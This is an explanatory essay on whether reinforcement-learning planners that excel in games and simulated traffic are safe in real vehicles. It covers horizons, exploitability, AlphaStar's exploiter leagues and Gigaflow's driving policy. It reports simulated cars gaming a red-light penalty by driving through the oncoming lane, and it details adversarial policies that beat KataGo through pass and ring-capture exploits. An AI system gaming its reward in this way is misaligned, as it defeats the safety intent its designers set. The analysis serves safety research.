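# Safety of reinforcement-learning planners over long horizons in robots and vehicles

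## Reinforcement-learning planners and the meanings of horizon

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself so that its later actions collect more reward. Some programs trained this way now act well over long periods among other agents. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at a team video game whose matches run to about 20,000 decisions. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulated driver that averages 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. Engineers use similar methods to train controllers for walking robots and drones.

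A program that plans this well would be a safe driver of a real car only if several other things were also true. People tend to overlook these conditions because they use the word "horizon" for at least four different lengths of time.

### A car merging into traffic

*Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play* (Tang, 2020) simulates a difficult motorway merge. A car must join from a slip road while sharing the road with up to about ten other vehicles, some of which are heading for an exit at the same point.

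The standard way to write such a problem is as a Markov decision process, which has four parts: states, actions, a transition rule and a reward. A state consists of every vehicle's position and speed and the shape of the road. The actions here are steering, acceleration and the turn signal. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities do not depend on earlier history. For the reward, Tang gave +100 for reaching the chosen exit or lane, −500 for a collision and −250 for leaving the road, plus smaller terms for speed, lane position and smooth steering.

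A real driver never has the whole state, because other drivers' intentions are hidden. Tang's car receives an overhead image of the scene and 76 numbers describing its route and its eight nearest neighbours, taken from the last two frames. The policy is the function, here a neural network, that turns such observations into the next action. Tang's chooses one ten times a second. The simulator is the program that stands in for the transition rule, and its main advantage is that crashes in it do no real damage. Tang's policy trained for about 10 million steps, or 278 hours of driving.

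The policy should not grab the reward of the next tenth of a second at the expense of everything after it. So training maximises the expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The value function gives the expected return from a state if the car keeps following its current policy.

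The discount factor and reward values can make a risky action score higher than a safe one. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the car is at the end of the slip road. It can take a tight gap now, with a one-in-ten chance of a collision, or wait ten seconds for a gap that is certainly safe. Counting only the two large reward terms, the tight gap is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40. The safe gap comes 100 steps later and is worth 100 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37, so taking the tight gap is the better policy by this measure.

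In self-play, copies or earlier versions of the learning policy drive the other cars, so the traffic improves as the learner does. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the common form in driving research, in which one shared policy controls every vehicle and each vehicle samples its own action from its own observation. Tang introduced self-play in stages. In the first, the learning car met only rule-based cars, and Tang warns that if those cars always give way, the policy will likely learn to barge in. The second stage therefore mixed 30% rule-based cars, 30% cars running the first-stage policy and 40% running the current policy. A third stage added cars running policies from the second.

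Most of these projects improve the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). The program runs the current policy in many simulations at once. For each action taken, it estimates the advantage, which is how much better things went than the value function had predicted. It then changes the network to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. Because a batch of experience is only a good guide to policies close to the one that produced it, PPO tracks the ratio between the new and old probability of each action and removes any gain from pushing that ratio beyond a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. If the old policy took a certain gap with probability 0.10 and it went well, this round offers no gain for raising the probability above 0.12. After several passes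 over the batch, the program discards it and collects a new one. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with the band and −0.39 without it. The band limits how far the policy moves in one update but does not restrict what the car may do.

### Planning by search and planning inside a network

A car can plan a merge by searching. It uses a model of how traffic moves to simulate several candidate manoeuvres, scores the results, carries out the start of the best one, and then repeats this a moment later. The Go program AlphaGo combined reinforcement learning with a similar search over future moves. According to Tang, driving software usually looks for a large enough gap first and then computes a path into it. This becomes difficult when two cars try to enter the same gap, because each one's best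 move depends on how the other will react.

The merging policy described above does none of this when it drives. It takes in observations and outputs an action. There is some evidence that such a policy can still plan. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put an obstruction 156 metres ahead on their simulated car's route, and the car took another way round, although the system has no search module. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained small additional networks to predict from OpenAI Five's internal memory which enemy buildings its team would attack. They found signs of these objectives 30 to 90 seconds before the event.

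The obstruction seems to be better evidence than the readout. A successful readout shows that the memory contains information about the future, but the policy may make little use of it. Moving an obstacle and seeing the route change shows that something far away affects the present action. Neither result shows that the network compares alternatives internally, as a search does. It may have learned something more like a very large set of effective responses to particular situations.

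For questions of safety, it makes sense to call both kinds of system planners, because both choose actions for their later consequences and can choose badly for the same reasons (a wrong objective, a wrong model of other drivers). The difference matters more for inspection, because a search leaves a list of candidate paths and scores that an engineer can read after a near miss, while a trained network requires experiments like the ones just described. Many systems combine the two by searching a limited number of steps ahead and using a learned value function to estimate the value of what follows.

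### Four lengths of time

An **episode** is one run of the task, starting when the simulator resets. Tang's episodes end on arrival, on a crash, on leaving the road, or after 1,000 steps, which is 100 seconds. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) uses episodes of 20 to 40 seconds. Consequences beyond that limit still count, because when an episode runs out of time, the training program adds the value function's estimate of what would have followed. OpenAI Five is an extreme case. According to Raiman and colleagues, each update propagated errors back through only 2.1 seconds of play, while the discount factor was 1 − 1/6300, which corresponds to 14 minutes.

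Those 14 minutes are an **effective horizon**, the span over which discounted rewards still count. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), so a steady reward is worth as much as if it lasted 1/(1 − γ) steps at full weight and then stopped. With steps of length T, Berner and colleagues define the horizon as

H = T/(1 − γ).

For a car that acts ten times a second with γ = 0.99, this horizon is 0.1/0.01 = 10 seconds. Rewards beyond 10 seconds still count, but their weight falls gradually, from 37% at 10 seconds to 5% at 30 seconds and about 0.2% at one minute. A collision that was certain to happen one minute ahead would then add −1.2 to the sum, equal in size to Tang's speed reward for a single step at 12 metres per second. The horizon also depends on the step length. With one decision per second, the same γ gives 100 seconds, so a discount factor doesn't determine the horizon in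 seconds unless the step length is also given.

An explicit planner's **look-ahead** is how far ahead it searches. If a car simulates its candidate paths for five seconds, a queue it would reach in eight does not affect its choice unless a value function at the end of the search accounts for it. A purely implicit planner has no set look-ahead. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues consider this an advantage over planners with a fixed one, and their obstruction test supports that view. But the policy still cannot react to anything missing from its inputs. The cars in Sisask and colleagues' work observe objects within 100 metres, which is five seconds of driving at 20 metres per second, regardless of γ.

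**Exposure** is the total time or distance over which the deployed machine can fail. A car driven for two hours a day over seven years runs for about 5,000 hours. At ten decisions per second, that is 180 million decisions, or 1.8 million consecutive ten-second stretches.

A ten-second horizon does not by itself make this car unsafe. The horizon moves with the car, and a policy that always avoids trouble for the next ten seconds avoids most trouble, since collisions usually develop within seconds. The exceptions are situations that the car enters long before they become dangerous, such as a lane from which there will be no way out. Longer exposure gives rare failures more chances to occur. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance per ten-second stretch is practically invisible in training, but about two can be expected over those 5,000 hours. This assumes that the chance stays constant, which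 it may not if small errors carry the car into states it has rarely met and so lead to larger errors. A longer effective horizon does little about rare failures or compounding errors, because it changes which consequences the policy weighs but does not determine how often the policy gets them wrong.

### From planning skill to a safe machine

The argument from success in games and simulated traffic to safety on a real road can be set out as six premises:

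1. Agents trained by reinforcement learning plan well over long horizons among other agents.
2. This skill is reliable, also in situations and among partners that training seldom produced.
3. The objective that the agents maximise captures safety.
4. The skill transfers from the simulator to the physical machine.
5. Something or someone can catch the failures that remain.
6. The evidence for all of this is enough for release.

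Each can be true while the next is false.

Tang's results show that a policy can be skilled without being reliable. After the first stage of training, the learned policy completed 94.8% of its merges among the rule-based cars it had practised with, and collided in 4.0% of trials. Among an even mixture of those cars and learned ones, it completed 77.2% and collided in 12.4%. After three stages of self-play, it completed 98.2% and collided in 1.4% in the mixture used for the last stage. The rule-based cars completed only 62.8% of their merges but collided in just 0.8% of trials, so the first learned policy was much better at merging but also crashed more often. The collision counts behind this comparison are small (two for the rule-based cars and ten for the learned policy, in 250 trials each), and Tang attributes most collisions between the two kinds of car to the rule-based ones. Self-play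 also never includes human drivers. *SPACeR* (2025), a paper on making self-play more human-like, warns that policies which maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people.

A perfectly reliable policy would still take the tight gap in the earlier calculation every time, because the rewards make it the better choice. Rewards also favoured an unsafe choice in an experiment by Sisask and colleagues, who penalised simulated cars for crossing a line at a red light. The line covered only the lane entering the junction, so some cars avoided the penalty by driving around it through the oncoming lane. Making their policy more reliable would make them do this more regularly. The manoeuvre accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected by hand.

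Even with the right objective, a policy learned in simulation may not transfer to a real car. *Pictura* (2026), on self-play from camera-like views, notes that agents in the fastest simulators act on exact information about their surroundings that hardly any on-board sensor can supply. Differences in vehicle physics also cause trouble, even between simulators. Sisask and colleagues found that their policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator, until training included random variation in how strongly the car responds to steering and acceleration, a simple case of domain randomisation. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that they worked entirely in simulation and that claims about the physical world must wait for methods of transfer.

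Even if transfer succeeds, the planner may still fail in ways that nothing catches. With the hardest braking that Tang's simulator permits, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 33 metres to stop, so a monitor that first detects a stationary vehicle 25 metres ahead is too late. Stopping is also not always safe. In one of Tang's failure cases, the merging car brakes in time to avoid the vehicle in front but is hit by the one behind. Unlike the other premises, the fifth can compensate when the others fail. If a safeguard caught every dangerous action, a mediocre planner would delay its passengers but do little other harm. Much of the disagreement about learned planners is therefore about how much one can reasonably expect of the safeguard.

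Finally, the safeguard may work perfectly without anyone being able to know it. If 250 test merges on a real road, as many as Tang ran in each simulated condition, produced no collisions, the usual statistical rule (three divided by the number of trials) would exclude only collision rates above about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, someone who merges twice a day would have a collision about every six weeks. Millions of collision-free merges in a simulator would give a very small bound, but only on the collision rate in the simulator. That bound carries over to the road only if the fourth premise is already true.

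## Skill and exploitable weaknesses in long multi-agent games

Much of the confidence in learned planners comes from games, above all from OpenAI Five's victory over the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019. Games are also a good test of whether a skilled policy is reliable, because thousands of people have tried to beat these systems by any means they could think of, and some researchers have trained programs solely to beat them.

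### OpenAI Five and longer horizons

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each defend a base, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other's base. A match lasts about 45 minutes. Each player controls a hero with its own abilities and sees only the parts of the map near the team's units and buildings. OpenAI Five ran five copies of one network, one for each hero. Every 0.13 seconds, each copy received about 16,000 numbers describing the visible part of the game and chose among thousands of possible actions.

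The system played a reduced version of the game, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without the items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules determined some actions, such as which items to buy and how to move the courier that delivers them. Berner and colleagues found that early training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17, and they suspect that the full system could have learned the larger set with roughly that much extra effort. They did not try this at full scale, so the system's match results apply only to the reduced game.

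The policy learned by self-play, with 80% of its training games against its own latest version and 20% against older ones. A policy that trains only against its latest version can forget how to beat other styles of play. To reduce this risk, the training program kept a score for each old version, lowered the score whenever the current policy beat that version, and chose high-scoring versions more often, so the policy kept playing the old versions it still had trouble beating.

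Berner and colleagues also tested the effect of a longer effective horizon. They took a policy that was already skilled after training with a 180-second horizon and trained copies of it further with different horizons. One copy kept the 180-second horizon to control for the extra training. Copies with longer horizons beat the starting policy more often, up to the longest horizons tested (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains shrank towards the top of the range. In a smaller experiment, the researchers removed intermediate rewards for things like gold and damaged buildings, kept only the reward for winning or losing, and set the horizon to one hour. The policy learned much more slowly but still came to beat a hand-written opponent consistently.

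OpenAI Five showed that PPO can connect an action with consequences many minutes later without hierarchical methods, which supply the agent with ready-made sequences of actions. This surprised people at the time, because many had expected such long games to need those methods.

The very long horizon may not have mattered much for beating the champions. Rerun, a version the team later trained from scratch, used a horizon of 6 minutes and matched the champion-beating version. Berner and colleagues therefore list the original system's late increase from 6 to 14 minutes among the changes that turned out to be unimportant.

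### Objectives in the policy's memory

A win rate doesn't show whether a policy looks ahead. A hero that attacks a tower may be carrying out a plan to destroy it, or may only be maximizing damage over the next few seconds. Raiman and colleagues addressed this question with hidden-state decoders, small networks that found signs of objectives 30 to 90 seconds before the event.

The "hidden state" is the policy's memory, a list of numbers that the network carries from one step to the next. A decoder learns to predict from this list whether, for example, a given hero will soon help to destroy a certain building. Its target is 1 just before the event and shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/900 for every step further back, so an event two minutes away has a target of about 0.37. The training data came in 34-second slices, which rarely contained the event, so the decoder's own prediction at the end of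 each slice was used in place of the unseen future, as a value function's estimate is in reinforcement learning. Raiman and colleagues then set a threshold that turned the output into a yes or no, and checked the answers on 1,000 self-play games. According to Berner and colleagues, the building predictions did not feed back into the policy, so these decoders did not themselves put the information in the hidden state.

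In the second game against the champions, a decoder predicted an attack on a tower at the top of the map. The team reached the tower 27 seconds later, and by then the prediction also included a tower on the left side of the enemy's base. After another 36 seconds an enemy hero arrived to defend that tower, and the predicted attack disappeared. This looks very much like the policy dropping a plan when circumstances changed, but the decoder can't distinguish a dropped plan from an updated forecast.

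The forecast reading is worth taking seriously because decoders that Raiman and colleagues trained on the same memory could also predict which buildings the *enemy* would destroy. These predictions kept improving until the end of training (56,000 versions), while predictions of the team's own objectives peaked after about 10,000. The information about the enemy's next target isn't the policy's own plan. The information about the team's own next target could also be a forecast, just as an experienced spectator can often see where an attack is going to come without having any say in it.

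Training the same decoder on the raw observations would show how much the memory adds. Altering the memory would show whether the team then attacks a different building. If the team did, the memory would contain a plan in the sense that matters for safety, a stored state that causes later behaviour.

A decoder might still be useful for warning that a vehicle is about to do something odd, whether or not the decoder reads a plan. But the predictions were sometimes wrong, which Raiman and colleagues attributed to hidden information and unpredictable enemy players. Engineers would most want such a warning when other people do something unexpected, and it would be least reliable in those cases.

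### What the 99.4% measures

After OpenAI Five beat the champions, OpenAI let the public play against it online for four days, in an event called Arena. Berner and colleagues wanted to know whether creative or unusual play could beat the system consistently, which a match against one professional team cannot show. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. It lost 42 games, to 29 different teams.

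The 7,215 wins include 3,140 games that the human players abandoned. Excluding these leaves 4,117 games and raises the loss rate from 0.6% to about 1.0% (42/4,117). GamesBeat mixed the two counts, printing the 4,075 completed wins next to the 99.4% win rate for all games. People mostly abandoned games they were losing, so excluding those games overstates the policy's loss rate. Some probably left for technical or personal reasons, so counting every abandoned game as a win understates it.

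The amount of evidence is also modest compared with how long a vehicle runs. At 45 minutes each, 4,117 games come to about 3,100 hours of play, while the car in the earlier example runs for about 5,000 hours.

How the losses were distributed matters more than the exact rate. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), a single team won 10 of the 42 games the bot lost, and three others won three in a row. These four teams, out of more than three thousand, therefore account for at least 19 of the losses. According to ONE Esports, the ten wins came in one unbroken streak, and the team used split-pushing throughout, which roughly means attacking buildings in different parts of the map instead of meeting the other team head on. If the bot had an independent 1% chance of losing each game, ten straight losses would have a probability of 1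 in 10²⁰. So the 1% is an average over opponents whose chances of winning ranged from close to zero for most of them to close to one for this team during its streak.

OpenAI interpreted the same results more favourably. Greg Brockman, then its chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that the Dota community had worked together to catalogue every weakness, and that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that hand-programmed bots suffer from. The evidence partly supports him. It took 459 games before any human team won. An earlier OpenAI bot, which played one against one in 2017, did much worse when OpenAI invited people to beat it by any means. In over 1,000 games, they found three kinds of trick that worked, one of which was to lead a growing crowd of minor units on a chase around the map until the bot's tower fell. In August 2018, OpenAI let the audience choose the heroes for OpenAI Five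 in the third game of a match, and the audience deliberately chose badly. The humans, who had already lost the match, won that game (OpenAI, 2018). The system that played in Arena was clearly harder to beat than its predecessors, but four days of public play can only show that no exploit was both easy to use and quick to find.

Rerun needed about a fifth of the computation used to train OpenAI Five because it trained from the start on the final version of the game, while OpenAI Five had gone through more than twenty changes to the game's rules and to its own inputs and network. When training stopped, Rerun was beating the final OpenAI Five in over 98% of games, even though OpenAI Five had won about 99% of its games against the public.

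A change made during debugging suggests that the approach that beat the champions left room for improvement. A team member replaced 128 of the network's learned parameters with zeros, and the altered policy won about 55% of its games against the original. Berner and colleagues think training missed this improvement because the change barely affected the intermediate rewards, even though it affected winning.

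### Exploitability and average win rate

An average win rate depends on who turns up. Exploitability asks how badly a policy does against the opponent that suits it least. If u(σ, π) is the average score that an opponent σ gets against a fixed policy π, and v is the score that the opponent could expect if both sides played perfectly, then the exploitability of π is

E(π) = max u(σ, π) − v,

where the maximum runs over all possible opponents σ.

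Rock-paper-scissors shows how far win rate and exploitability can diverge. In a town where 98 of every 100 people always play scissors and the other two always play paper, someone who always plays rock wins 98% of the time. That player also has the highest possible exploitability, because anyone who notices the pattern can play paper and win every game. Someone who picks at random wins only a third of the time but has zero exploitability, because no opponent can do better than break even against them on average.

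Nobody can compute exploitability exactly in a game as large as Dota 2 or Go, because that would mean finding the maximum over every possible way of playing. Results against any particular opponent give a lower bound. If two equally perfect Dota teams would each win half their games, Rerun's 98% win rate shows that the exploitability of OpenAI Five was at least 48 percentage points out of a possible 50. An opponent that wins proves that a weakness exists, but failing to find one after a long search proves very little, since a better search might succeed.

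Rerun was a better player overall, and losing to a better player need not reveal a specific weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) look for an attacker that beats a strong program but loses to players the program would easily beat. Such an attacker must have found a specific weakness, because it lacks the general skill to win otherwise.

### AlphaStar's league of exploiters

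One response is to search for exploits during training. DeepMind did this on a large scale with AlphaStar, its system for the strategy game StarCraft II. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, with roughly 10²⁶ possibilities at each step. Strategies beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a policy that learns to beat its latest version can cycle through them without getting stronger overall.

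*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a league of twelve learning agents, which all started from networks trained to imitate human games. Three **main agents**, one for each of the game's races, were meant to become good at the whole game. Three **main exploiters** trained only to beat the current main agents. Six **league exploiters** looked for strategies that would beat every policy in the league. The program periodically added a frozen copy of an agent to the pool of opponents, which grew to almost 900 over 44 days.

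The main agents spent 35% of their games on ordinary self-play. Most of the rest were against frozen opponents, and the agents played harder opponents more often. If x is the agent's chance of beating an opponent, the opponent's weight is (1 − x)ᵖ for some positive p. With p = 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one that it beats 90% of the time, and one that it always beats never comes up. This weighting pushes the agent to beat every opponent. Vinyals and colleagues warn that maximizing the average win rate instead may produce policies that are easy to exploit, because exploits are strong but rare strategies and may have little effect on the average.

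A main exploiter joined the pool once it had beaten all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after a time limit. The program then reset it to its human-imitating starting point so that it would start its search again. An exploiter did not have to be a good player in general. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing flaws and don't mind whether they would beat anyone else.

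In smaller experiments on one map and one pairing of races, the main agents' rating rose from 1,540 without exploiters to 1,693 with main exploiters and 1,824 with both kinds. The researchers' measure of how well the whole league resists exploitation rose much more steeply, from 6% to 35% and then 62%. Policies with similar ratings can also differ greatly in how exploitable they are. Plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519, and mixing it with hard frozen opponents gave 1,540, a difference that corresponds to winning about 53% of games. But in each policy's worst result against its own past versions, plain self-play won 46% of games and the mixture won 71%.

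AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, above 99.8% of ranked human players. It played under anonymous accounts, against opponents who did not know what they were facing. Vinyals and colleagues say these games do not measure how it would hold up under repeated play. One professional player, Grzegorz Komincz, told DeepMind that he could still spot some of its weaknesses. Exploiters help only with the weaknesses they find, and they can miss some. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that exploiters given explicit goals were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's.

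### Adversarial policies in simulated robots and Go

An adversarial policy is trained to beat one fixed opponent, usually called the victim. Gleave and colleagues introduced the idea in 2020 with simulated robots. Earlier attacks on learned policies had mostly tampered with what the victim sees, for instance by altering its camera image. Here the attacker is another body in the same world and can affect the victim only by how it moves. According to Wang and colleagues, it could often win by inducing small changes in the victim's actions. The victims were not especially skilled, so the experiments left open whether a very strong policy would have the same problem.

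Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning with a search through possible continuations. The size of the search is the number of positions it visits before each move. An attack seemed unlikely to succeed because KataGo had trained entirely against an opponent that was trying to win.

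The attacker began with a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. This required running KataGo on any position, which anyone with a downloaded copy can do, but not access to its weights. To give the attacker some chance of winning, the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo, then moved on to stronger ones with more search as it improved.

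The first attack used a quirk in the rules for computer Go, where the game ends after two passes in a row. The attacker left a few stray stones in areas that KataGo effectively controlled, and KataGo passed without clearing them. The attacker then passed too, and under the strict scoring rules those areas did not count for KataGo. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with about 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. These wins arguably relied on a technicality, and after the researchers added a rule against premature passing, the attacker lost all 1,000 of its games.

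They then trained a second attacker against the repaired program, and it found a deeper weakness. It induces KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures the whole group. The table shows the attacker's results and those of the later attempt at a defence.

| KataGo version | Positions searched per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired against passing | none (network only) | 1,048 | 100% |
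| Repaired against passing | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |
| Trained on ring positions | 32 | 50 | 0% |
| Trained on ring positions, attacker retrained | 4,096 | 400 | 47% |
| Trained on ring positions, attacker retrained | 100,000 | 40 | 17.5% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Their attacker beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo would easily beat. The researchers were looking for this kind of circular result.

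For most of a losing game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapses just one move before the capture, too late to save the ring. The network evidently misjudges this whole class of positions, plausibly because it was trained through self-play. Both players in the training games had the same weakness. If neither steers towards a ring or can attack one, the games contain few examples from which the network could learn that rings are vulnerable. Wang and colleagues note that self-play tends to find and remove the easy exploits, leaving those that the policy is unlikely to find on its own.

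Extra search gives only limited protection. When the program searched 10 million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of a small sample of games. A search explores a limited number of moves ahead, then uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. If the capture lies beyond the end of a deeper search too, the network makes the same mistake at a later position. A vehicle that searches a few seconds ahead and uses a learned value function for the rest would have the same problem.

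Other Go programs share the weakness. The attacker had trained only on KataGo, yet it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help, and even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Others have since used the method against several Go programs. Wang and colleagues also cite independent work by Timbers and colleagues, whose attacker played a private copy of AlphaZero, a program of the same general type. It won 90% of games when AlphaZero did not search and 65% when AlphaZero searched 800 positions.

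In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. This stopped the original attacker, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games against a version that used only a little search. This supports the explanation above, because a few examples of the missing positions were enough. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved program. It recovered to winning 47% of games against a version that searched 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing rings but in a slightly different way.

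So the defence had mostly trained KataGo to resist one attacker, and the underlying weakness was still there. But the second attack took more computation for each point of win rate than the attack on the undefended program, and it won less often when KataGo searched more. The researchers think it plausible that much more training of this kind would eventually make the attack require too much computation to be practical. They also suggest that leagues like AlphaStar's may be more robust than ordinary self-play, though they take more computation. It is hard to say whether a league would have found the ring attack. AlphaStar's exploiters start from human play and are probably best at finding strategies close to it, whereas the Go attacker started from random moves and ended up with a style that no serious player would have adopted.

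### Whether other road users are adversaries

One objection is that this has little to do with driving. Other drivers do not use months of computing time to search for a way to make a car crash, and any crash they caused would probably involve them too. A game also has to have a loser, while nearly everyone on a road wants to get past the others safely.

This reply correctly distinguishes exploitability from an accident rate. How often a weakness causes harm in ordinary traffic depends on how often traffic produces the situation in which the policy is weak, whereas an adversary produces that situation on purpose. KataGo's history gives the reply some support. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before their work. If years of play by people trying to win did not uncover the ring attack,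 chance alone would probably not produce it very often.

But "not very often" may be too often for a large fleet. Among ten thousand cars like the one in the earlier example, a dangerous situation that arises by chance once in a billion ten-second stretches would come up about 18 times. A weakness shows up less often in use when there are no adversaries, but nobody can tell whether it is rare enough without knowing what it is. Adversarial training is a good way to find out. In vehicle testing, it therefore makes sense to use an attacker to list situations in which the policy fails, and then to estimate from real traffic how often each one occurs. Researchers have applied a similar search to walking robots.

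People can also exploit a policy without meaning any harm. If a car always brakes for anyone who edges out in front of it, some drivers will learn to edge out to save a few seconds. Tang warned of the same process with the roles reversed, in which a policy learns to exploit simulated cars that always give way. Commuters who meet the same model of car every morning play against it repeatedly, which AlphaStar's anonymous matches did not allow. If every car in a fleet runs the same policy, a trick that works on one works on all of them, and people can share it, as the Go players did. A car tested among drivers who had never met it could therefore face a different mix of situations a year after release.

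A policy trained by self-play can also be unsafe among well-meaning partners, contrary to what the reply assumes. Self-play has its strongest theoretical guarantees in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. In these games, idealised versions of self-play converge on a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A policy at such an equilibrium is unexploitable, meaning that no opponent can get more than the value of the game against it. Driving involves many parties with largely shared interests, and it can have several incompatible equilibria. Suppose two cars meet in a narrow street with no markings. They pass safely if both pull to their own left or both pull to their own right. Copies of one policy will settle on one of these conventions and might never collide in training, however long it lasts. If one of them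 then meets a careful human with the opposite habit, the two cars drive into each other. The human hasn't exploited the policy, and more self-play would not have revealed the problem, because every partner in training shared the convention. Only tests with drivers who took no part in the training can reveal it.

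## Driving policies trained by self-play

A driving policy trained by self-play may learn conventions that only its copies share. Researchers can test for this by taking a policy that almost never crashes among its copies and simulating it in different traffic. The results vary a lot between policies. The most successful policy so far comes from Gigaflow, a simulator and training program that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues built at Apple.

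### How Gigaflow trains a driver

Gigaflow represents traffic as rectangles moving over a map, with no camera images or other raw sensor data. This makes it fast enough for eight graphics processors to run 38,400 separate worlds at once, with up to 150 road users in each, and produce about 42 years of driving experience per hour.

An episode begins with one of eight maps, which the program stretches, shears or mirrors for variety. The program places road users at random and gives each a destination, often with waypoints. Every 0.3 seconds, each road user receives its own speed and position in the lane, the shape of the nearby road, any traffic lights, and the position, size and velocity of up to 20 others within 200 metres. It does not receive the others' destinations. The policy then picks one of 12 actions, each combining a change in forward acceleration with a change in sideways acceleration.

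One network controls every road user. They behave differently because of reward conditioning: the program draws a random set of reward weights for each of them and gives these weights to the policy as part of its input. The collision term, for example, is

−(α + 0.1v),

where v is the speed in metres per second and α is a random number between 0 and 3. At 10 metres per second, a crash costs the least careful drivers 1 point and the most careful ones 4, while reaching a waypoint or destination earns 1. The penalty for crossing the stop line at a red light varies from 0 to 1, so some drivers stop reliably and others often don't. No driver can see another's weights, so the policy has to learn to cope with careful and reckless drivers without knowing which is which.

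The program also varies the vehicles' length, from 0.8 to 7 metres, and their response to the accelerator and steering, by up to about 25%. Up to 5% of road users occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake hard for no reason. These erratic drivers serve only as hazards, and the program leaves their experience out of the training data.

PPO then improves the policy, using only the steps whose advantage is at least about 1% of the largest recent one. Little can be learned from the other steps, because most driving is uneventful and the value function already predicts the outcome well. Discarding them, about 80% of the total, more than doubles the speed of training. In smaller test runs it also led to a better final policy, which surprised the researchers. The full run took under ten days and covered a trillion steps, which is 1.6 billion km or 9,500 years of driving.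 At the quoted cost of less than $5 per million km, the run cost under $8,000.

With a discount factor of 0.999 and steps of 0.3 seconds, the effective horizon is 300 seconds, or five minutes. But discounting still reduces the value of rewards that come after a wait, so a policy trained with long red lights could learn to run them. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues avoided this by limiting red lights to 10 seconds during training. They report that the policy still waits at much longer ones. This is plausible because the network has no memory, so its output at a red light can't depend on how long the vehicle has waited.

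### Benchmark scores and the 3 million kilometres

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one trained policy on three public benchmarks without further training. In CARLA, it drove routes of 1 to 3 km with staged hazards, such as a pedestrian suddenly running into the road. It scored 93, 99 and 92 out of 100 on three sets of routes, while the best earlier program scored 90, 92 and 83 in the same set-up. On nuPlan, which uses short scenes from recorded traffic, it scored 93.8 and the best earlier planner 92.2. On Waymax, which uses 8-second scenes recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo, it scored 99.2% and the best earlier learned planner at most 94.3%. Replaying the human driver's recorded actions scored at most 99.1%, so the policy has probably reached the limit of what this benchmark can measure.

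The paper describes these tests as driving "amidst human drivers", which is a generous description. The other cars in nuPlan and Waymax start where recorded cars started, but a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) then controls their speed. A car's acceleration under this model is

dv/dt = a[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²],

where a is its maximum acceleration, v₀ its preferred speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s\* the gap it tries to keep. On an empty road, a car at half its preferred speed accelerates at 94% of the maximum. As the gap shrinks towards s\*, the last term grows and the car slows down. The formula contains nothing about cars that are about to merge from the side, and nothing about negotiation. Doing well among such cars shows that the policy can drive with partners it never trained with, but these partners are much more predictable than people.

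The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes. After examining each one, the researchers attributed 56% to the simulator's cars, some of which swerved into the policy's car, and 42% to scenes that started with vehicles already overlapping. Only five were avoidable and the policy's fault. The scenes total about 98 hours, so there was about one such collision per 20 hours of driving. The rate would presumably be lower in ordinary traffic, because the scenes come from Waymo's recordings, which contain many difficult interactions.

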